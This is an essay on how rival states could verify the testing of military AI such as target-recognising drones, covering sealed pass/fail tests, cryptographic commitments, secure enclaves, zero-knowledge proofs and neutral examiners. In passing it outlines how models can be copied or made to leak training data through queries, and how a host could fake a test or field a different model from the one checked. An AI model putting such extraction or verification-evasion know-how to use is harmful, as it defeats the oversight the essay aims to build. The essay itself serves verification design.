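A drone trial produces no tremor that a rival could record from abroad, so a visit cannot improve years of remote monitoring in the same way. Visitors learn only about the system they are shown, as it is that day.

Visitors may not learn even that much, because the host can fake the demonstration. It can train the model on pictures of the field where the demonstration will take place, or have a soldier in another room mark the tanks by hand. It is much harder to fake the size of an explosion a few metres from the visitors' own measuring cable.

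The host can also change the software the day after a visit. If an army retrains its model every month, an annual visit covers one version in twelve. Visitors could record the model file's checksum and compare it with that of the file on a drone in service. But each retraining produces a new checksum, even when the change is harmless, and visitors would need access to drones in service to make the comparison.

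### Copying a model through queries

Visitors who can submit images and see the model's answers may be able to use those answers to train a copy of it. Researchers first formalised this attack in 2016, against fairly simple models. In 2017, others copied deeper image classifiers and used the copies to make altered pictures that also fooled the originals, as *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) recounts. An enemy could use the same method against the drone without receiving any of the army's training data.

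The same methods now work, at least partly, on large commercial models. Many projects have trained language models on the answers of other models, according to *DistillGuard* (2026). *Let Them Steal* (2026) cites researchers who recovered parts of commercial language models with only moderate access, and a copy that outperformed the original on some benchmarks, so a rival's copy is not necessarily worse.

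Queries can also extract passages from a language model's training data. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) proved that a model can meet common privacy standards and still be vulnerable to this. If an army has trained a model on intelligence reports, leaking passages from them could be worse than losing the model.

A host can't prevent model copying by rejecting suspicious questions one at a time. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) explains that these attacks rely on many queries that each look plausible, so the pattern may appear only in the accumulated traffic. During a visit, capping the total number of questions is simpler, since three hundred yes-or-no answers would give a rival little to train on.

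But a cap does much less to stop the visitors from finding vulnerabilities. If they suspect that white nets hide tanks from the drone, 20 pictures with nets and 20 without could be enough to confirm it.

### What allies allow each other

Close allies already test equipment at each other's sites. *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021) reports that in August 2021 the United States had bilateral test and evaluation agreements with 11 countries, including Britain, France and Australia, and a joint programme with Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. Partners can pay to use a foreign test range or run a trial together. The Pentagon can also post staff to a partner's facilities, and the agreements provide a legal way to share test data.

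Stanley-Lockman thinks testing abroad is particularly useful for AI, because a system that works at an unfamiliar site gives allies better evidence of its reliability than one tested only at home. For example, an American drone that has flown in snow only in Alaska could be tested in Norway.

Stanley-Lockman warns that even allies may not want to share test data that reveals weaknesses, and that contractors often own the data. Separate procurement agreements can have annexes that specify which technical information the two governments may exchange.

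*To compete with China on military AI, US should set the standards*, a November 2025 Breaking Defense article by three CNAS experts, urged Washington to overhaul rules that block technology sharing with close allies. It did not identify the rules, but it listed AI models among what allies could share. This suggests that allies do not yet routinely open their models to each other, so it is hard to imagine a rival getting such access.

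Allied practice is only a rough upper limit on what rivals might share, however, because allies mainly want their equipment to work together and take a lot on trust. A government sometimes has more reason to prove something to a rival, which is why Soviet scientists placed cables next to an American bomb.

### The least access that would still be informative

Supporters of access can argue that it is the only level at which a rival does not have to take the host's word. That is true only if the visitors control part of the test. Suppose again that an army thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival skips tests, and that it will skip its own above 50%. If a rival that tests gives a clean demonstration 99% of the time and one that skips tests manages it 95% of the time, a clean demonstration lowers the figure only to 59%. If visitors choose the cases, the pass rates might be 90% and 30%, and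 a pass would lower it to 33%. (These numbers are invented too.)

The visitors do not need to see the drone's individual answers. The two sides could agree on one question, such as whether the drone mistakes no more than 2% of civilian vehicles in snow for tanks, and then proceed as follows:

1. The visitors bring 1,000 sealed pictures of buses, lorries and tractors in snow, plus some of old tanks, because a drone that never reported anything would otherwise pass.
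2. They choose a drone at random from one unit, and the host copies its model onto a computer with no network connection. Both sides have already tried out this computer on an open commercial model.
3. The computer runs the pictures and stores the result without showing it.
4. The host checks that the pictures match the agreed types, so that the visitors can't fill the set with a disguise they want to try.
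5. The computer displays "pass" or "fail", and the host wipes it.

A test with too few pictures could give a wrong result and cause the same sort of embarrassment as the Nevada readings. With 100 civilian pictures, a drone with a true error rate of 1% would fail about 8% of the time, and one with a true error rate of 5% would pass about 12% of the time. With 1,000 pictures, both mistakes would be very rare. The extra pictures would reveal almost nothing more, because the visitors would still see only one word.

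Choosing the drone at random makes it harder for the host to prepare a special one for the visitors. If only 20 of a unit's 200 drones carry a properly tested version, the visitors will pick one of the others nine times out of ten. Even a pass would not show how next month's version would perform or how the crew uses the drone. The host would also have to trust that the visitors' files contain no malicious code, and the visitors would have to trust that the host has not tampered with the computer. An outside body might help with both.

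There is a strong argument at present that rivals will never agree to any of this. The Joint Verification Experiment took place during a thaw in relations, supported a treaty both governments had already signed, and needed 105 pages of rules. No treaty limits untested drones, and the United States and China have not even agreed on what their incident channel covers. Still, American officials in Nevada said such visits had seemed unthinkable until very recently, and the first explosion came only eight months after the summit that approved the experiment.

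A less sensitive system would make a first attempt easier. When the Pentagon's Joint AI Center began working with Singapore's defence technology agency in 2019, they chose disaster relief, which Stanley-Lockman calls relatively uncontroversial. Rivals could run the sealed test on a drone that looks for people stranded in snow, though improvements to its detector might also help it find hidden soldiers.

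## Neutral third parties

The sealed drone test left each side worrying that the other had tampered with the computer or the files. An outside body could reduce that worry, but the term "neutral third party" can refer to four different jobs.

| Role | What the body would do | What it has to know | What a spy inside it could steal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host of talks | Provide rooms, interpreters and an agenda for testers from both armies | Who is coming and what they want to discuss | Notes of the talks |
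| Collector of incident reports | Take reports from many armies, remove identifying details and send out warnings | Every incident and, at first, who reported it | Faults that armies have not yet fixed |
| Holder of sealed evidence | Keep test plans and flight logs until a dispute arises | Almost nothing, if the owner encrypts the files | Files that the spy can't read |
| Examiner | Run an agreed test and announce only "pass" or "fail" | The model and the test pictures, unless a computer hides them | Possibly both sides' secrets |

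### Why American pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a ridge, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had discussed how low their clearance allowed them to fly. United Airlines had had a similar incident in October but shared it only within the company, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. *Secret is safe*, an article from the American pilots' association AOPA, says the airline did tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which didn't know what to do with the information.

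The FAA opened a reporting scheme in 1975 and received no reports in six months. The pilots' union said the FAA could not be the recipient because it also punishes pilots. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which cannot punish pilots, to run a new scheme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System. It opened in April 1976 and received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, which led to 130 warnings, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. By the end of 2023, it had received more than two million reports and issued 7,436 alerts.

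Two analysts read each report within five working days, and one may phone the reporter to clarify something. The staff then remove all identifying details and destroy the original. The FAA waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reported it within ten days and meets some other conditions. Accidents and crimes don't qualify. The programme says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

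NASA cannot order anyone to correct a fault, but its warnings have led to fixes. Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted marking that pilots could miss in bad weather, and a solar power plant in California repositioned mirrors that had dazzled pilots. The totals do not measure how many crashes the system has prevented.

A collector of military AI reports would find it harder than NASA does to keep its sources anonymous. NASA's system received 106,087 reports in 2023, so a single pilot can be hard to pick out. Ten armies might send 40 reports a year between them, and if only one of them flies drones over snow, a report about snow would identify that army. The collector would have to rewrite such reports in more general terms, and its analysts would need to understand the secret version to do this well.

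No one can offer a state the kind of immunity the FAA offers pilots. A government could still promise not to punish its own drone crews for honest reports, which would give the third party collecting the reports more information.

NASA is part of the same government as the FAA and receives FAA funding, so it is hardly neutral in the diplomatic sense. Pilots needed to believe only that NASA would not use their reports against them, whereas rival armies would need to believe the same of every government that might obtain the collector's files.

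### The Trilateral Initiative

The closest precedent for a neutral examiner comes from nuclear disarmament. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked out how the agency could check plutonium and uranium from the two countries' weapons programmes. They wanted to keep this material out of weapons permanently. Much of it was still in secret shapes and compositions, which the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty effectively barred the two countries from showing to IAEA inspectors.

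Shea, in *The Trilateral Initiative*, gives an insider's account, having headed the IAEA office for the project. The partners first looked for an instrument that could not pick up any secrets, but found none. They decided to let sensitive instruments take full measurements behind an information barrier, which would work much like the cable filter in the nuclear test treaty. For plutonium, the procedure was as follows:

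1. Inspectors watch a sealed container enter the measuring system and check its tag and seal.
2. Detectors behind the barrier measure the gamma rays and neutrons coming from the container.
3. The system checks whether plutonium is present, whether there is at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240, and whether the mass exceeds an agreed minimum.
4. The inspectors see only whether the container passed or failed.

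Plutonium with a ratio of either 15 or 20 would pass, so the inspectors would not learn the exact composition. They also would not learn whether the container held part of a warhead. The partners had considered identifying warheads by type, but chose the easier task of confirming the material. As the Arms Control Association's *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* argues, inspectors who cannot open a weapon have to accept some uncertainty.

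The partners held 98 joint events over six years, according to *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014), a conference abstract. Their working group found no technical problem that would prevent the inspections, and the partners had largely agreed on arrangements for one storage site in each country.

No inspection ever took place under the system, and Shea attributes this mostly to politics. Technical disagreements between the Americans and Russians had slowed the work. In 2000, the two countries reached a separate agreement on disposing of plutonium, which drew attention and political support away from the initiative. A different American team had negotiated that agreement, and the IAEA heard about it only when the talks were nearly over. The new Bush administration then withdrew support for a disarmament agenda that included the initiative, and Putin's government was less keen than its predecessor.

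In 2002, the partners declared the project a success and left the two states to negotiate agreements with the IAEA. Those negotiations never took place, according to *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, published by VCDNP, a disarmament centre in Vienna. Shea had reason to blame politicians rather than the design, but he admits that significant practical issues remained. The system never faced a host that was trying to cheat.

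The sealed drone test asks the same kind of pass-or-fail question, but about a model that can change, unlike plutonium in a sealed container.

### Sealing a test plan in advance

Suppose an army's test plan says that a new version passes if it mistakes no more than 2% of civilian vehicles for tanks. The trials show 3%, and somebody changes the limit in the plan to 4%. A rival who sees the plan later has no way to know. A cryptographic commitment prevents this, and the army can make one without showing anyone the plan:

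1. Before the trials, the army writes down the conditions it will test, the number of flights and the limits for passing.
2. It adds a long random number to the file and runs both through a hash function, a public formula that turns any file into a short fingerprint. Changing one digit in the file gives a completely different fingerprint.
3. It gives the fingerprint to the outside body, which records the date.
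4. After the trials, it does the same with the results.
5. In a dispute, the army hands over the files and the random numbers. The rival runs them through the same formula and compares the fingerprints.

According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), a commitment must be *hiding*, so that the fingerprint reveals nothing about the file, and *binding*, so that the owner cannot later open it to show something different. The random number makes the commitment hiding. Without it, if the file contained only the number of errors in 1,000 pictures, a rival could fingerprint every number from 0 to 1,000 and see which one matched.

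The army need not reveal everything in a dispute. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes commitments that the owner can open at chosen positions. If each of the drone's 1,440 combinations of conditions had its own entry, the army could prove what it recorded for light snow at 200 metres and keep the other 1,439 entries secret.

Without an outside body, an army could seal one plan with a limit of 2% and another with a limit of 4%, then open whichever suited it. The outside body can prevent this by accepting only one sealed plan per model version. It never needs to see the plan itself, so a spy on its staff would find only a list of dates and digital fingerprints.

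A commitment proves that nobody has changed the file since the army sealed it, but not that its contents are true. An army that skipped its winter trials could seal invented results. It could also refuse to open a real file, and the rival would learn only that it had refused.

### Testing a hidden model on hidden pictures

The examiner's job becomes much less sensitive if a computer can run the test without letting anyone see inside. Some modern chips have a protected area, called a secure enclave, that encrypts everything in its memory. Even the owner of the computer is not supposed to be able to read it. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, set out a way to use enclaves for AI tests. Applied to the drone, it would go roughly like this:

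1. The examiner starts an enclave with software that both armies have already inspected.
2. The chip signs a fingerprint of that software with a secret key from the manufacturer. Each army checks the signature and confirms that the fingerprint matches the software it inspected.
3. One army sends its encrypted model to the enclave, and the other sends its encrypted pictures.
4. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and releases only the agreed result.
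5. The chip signs a statement that ties the result to the fingerprints of the model and the test. The enclave then shuts down and erases its memory.

Keeping the pictures hidden also stops the model's developers from training on the test, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out.

Schnabl and colleagues tried the method on an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Their enclave had no graphics processor, so they had to compress the model, and it ran about 100 times slower than the full version did on a graphics processor.

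Newer chips have removed most of that penalty. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran large models on the same machine with and without confidential computing. A 229-billion-parameter model ran about 1.5% slower with it on four GPUs and 3% slower on eight. When the software was badly configured, the slowdown was 30 to 40%. Asad and Grunseid work for a company in the confidential computing business, and they measured only speed, not whether the protection would withstand an attack.

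In *Double Blind Evals* (November 2026), Trask, Messing and colleagues report what they believe is the first such test to combine one organisation's secret commercial model with another's secret benchmark. The model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The prompts, on subjects such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks, came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. AVERI, a non-profit research institute, encrypted the prompts and judged the answers.

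The pilot still required AVERI to trust Google. Google could not easily rebuild its model from public software, so AVERI had to accept some code that it could not inspect, and Google's own services checked the chip's signature. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review, not computing, were the main bottleneck.

An army that distrusts the chip maker could instead use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a committed model gave a certain answer and reveals nothing else about the model. The army would first commit to its model, then receive the rival's pictures, run the test on its own computers and produce the proof. It would see the pictures, but too late to retrain the model for them.

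Such proofs are slow to make but quick to check. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* cites a system that takes 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (pieces of text). *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds with the same system on a 7-billion-parameter model. Its own lighter method, which reveals a small random sample of the calculation instead of proving all of it, needed only milliseconds. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) also checks random samples, but lets the model run in its normal number format, which older systems had to convert.

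| Source | Model size | Method | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schnabl and colleagues | 8 billion parameters, compressed | Enclave without a graphics processor | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $0.12 on an unprotected graphics processor |
| Trask and colleagues | Not published | Enclave with a graphics processor | Not measured in the pilot |
| Asad and Grunseid | 229 billion | Enclave with 4 or 8 graphics processors | 1.5% to 3% of speed |
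| Xia and colleagues, citing an earlier system | 13 billion | Full zero-knowledge proof | About 13 minutes per pass |
| Song | 0.6 billion | Zero-knowledge proof of random samples | About 7.5 minutes per proof |

The drone's model is probably smaller than any of these. Xia and colleagues list a proof for GPT-2, an early language model, that took 21.8 seconds on an ordinary server. If each picture took as long, an army could prove its results on 1,000 pictures in about six hours. An image model would need a different amount of computing, but the time required is unlikely to stop two armies from doing this.

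### Is the tested model the one in the field?

Neither a commitment nor a protected test can prove that the model an army submits is the one in its drones. The army could send a carefully tested version to the enclave and fly another, and the signed statement would still be genuine.

Comparing fingerprints would help if inspectors could reach the drones. Shea's working group planned its samples around the possibility of a state diverting about 1% of its material. If the same share of an army's 200 drones had the wrong model, that would be two drones, and inspectors would have to check about 155 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If 20 drones had the wrong model, checking 27 would give the same chance.

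The drone could instead carry its own enclave and sign a statement about the model it is running. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes running both the test and the deployed model in enclaves, and considers this nearly solved in theory for basic evaluations. But it warns that existing hardware may not be secure enough for use between states. Companies designed enclaves mainly for renting out computers, whereas an army with physical possession of the drone can spend months attacking the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a substantial but narrowing gap between commercial protection and protection that would resist a state with physical access.

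Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use their method after an accident to prove which model had been driving and that it had passed its audit. The operator of a drone with a secure enough chip could do the same after an apparently mistaken strike, though the proof would not show whether the strike was deliberate.

The proofs also have gaps. With Song's default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. A full proof is stricter, but it shows only that the model gave these answers to these pictures.

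### UN inspectors in Iraq

The strongest warning against neutral examiners comes from the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which inspected Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War of 1991. According to TIME, Scott Ritter, a former US Marine who led inspections, persuaded Israeli intelligence to provide scanners, which inspectors carried in backpacks to listen to Iraqi security units. Ritter and UNSCOM's first chairman, Rolf Ekeus, insisted that the UN ran this operation. But in a press report archived by Global Policy Forum, Ritter also said that the United States took it over in March 1998.

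Another operation was harder to defend. In March 1999, the Washington Post reported that American technicians had hidden antennas in equipment they installed for UNSCOM in 1996. The equipment sent pictures from the inspectors' cameras to their Baghdad headquarters, while the antennas picked up messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. Springer notes in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that the eavesdropping had nothing to do with finding banned weapons and that UNSCOM reportedly did not know about it. Ekeus and his successor, Richard Butler, denied knowing about it, and the White House declined to comment directly. Ekeus later told Swedish radio that the United States had manipulated the inspections, according to the blog Musings on Iraq (2018).

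By then Iraq was blocking all inspections and Russia wanted to abolish UNSCOM, which the Security Council replaced in December 1999. Yet in March of that year a UN panel had concluded that most of Iraq's banned weapons programmes were gone. A body that spies had penetrated could therefore still do useful work, though that would do little to reassure an army whose secrets had leaked.

The panel recommended employing inspectors directly wherever possible instead of borrowing them from governments. That would reduce divided loyalties but make recruiting harder, because few people know how to test military AI and most of them work for armies, contractors or AI companies. Recruiting would be easier if the two armies' own experts designed the test and the examiner's staff only had to run it. NASA relies heavily on experienced pilots and controllers, and an AI examiner could similarly hire retired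 testers, though their nationality could still divide their loyalties.

Career staff also would not have found the antennas without taking the equipment apart. For an AI examiner, the equivalent would be a rigged chip. The enclaves in these experiments depend on American companies, and Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that US intelligence has the signing keys. The examiner could run the test on an American chip and a Chinese one, and accept the result only if it was the same on both. Schnabl and colleagues point out that using several types of chip makes the result more credible, but that one compromised chip is enough to leak the model and the pictures.

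Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that verifying military AI would require a "universally trusted computational architecture", which does not exist. This is a fair objection to an examiner that holds both sides' secrets, but a much weaker one to a body that holds only a list of fingerprints, because each army could keep a copy of the list and would notice if anyone changed it.

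### UN bodies, Switzerland and Singapore

UN bodies would suit the collector's role best, because they could ask a larger pool of armies for reports. The UN's disarmament research institute in Geneva already studies military AI and could also host talks. As an examiner, the UN would probably be more acceptable to China than to the United States, given Kratsios's warning about global governance. The IAEA knows far more than other UN-linked bodies about inspecting secret objects, but its mandate is nuclear and it would have to hire almost all its AI testers.

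Switzerland is an obvious host. The first official US–China talks on AI took place in Geneva, and Swiss diplomats have carried messages between Washington and Tehran for decades. But states have less reason to trust Switzerland with sealed equipment. For years the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged encryption machines to governments around the world. After the story came out in 2020, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that Swiss intelligence had known since the 1990s. Switzerland could still keep a register of fingerprints, because the register would contain little worth stealing.

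Singapore has the most relevant technical experience of the three. Its AI Safety Institute took part in the Google pilot and tested Gemini with its own secret prompts about harmful content in Singapore. Singapore also has working relations with both powers. However, China would notice that US warships use Singapore's naval base and that its defence technology agency has worked with the Pentagon on AI.

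Singapore could sensibly start by testing an open commercial model on secret pictures from both countries. The three governments would still have to settle difficult practical questions, starting with whose chips to use.
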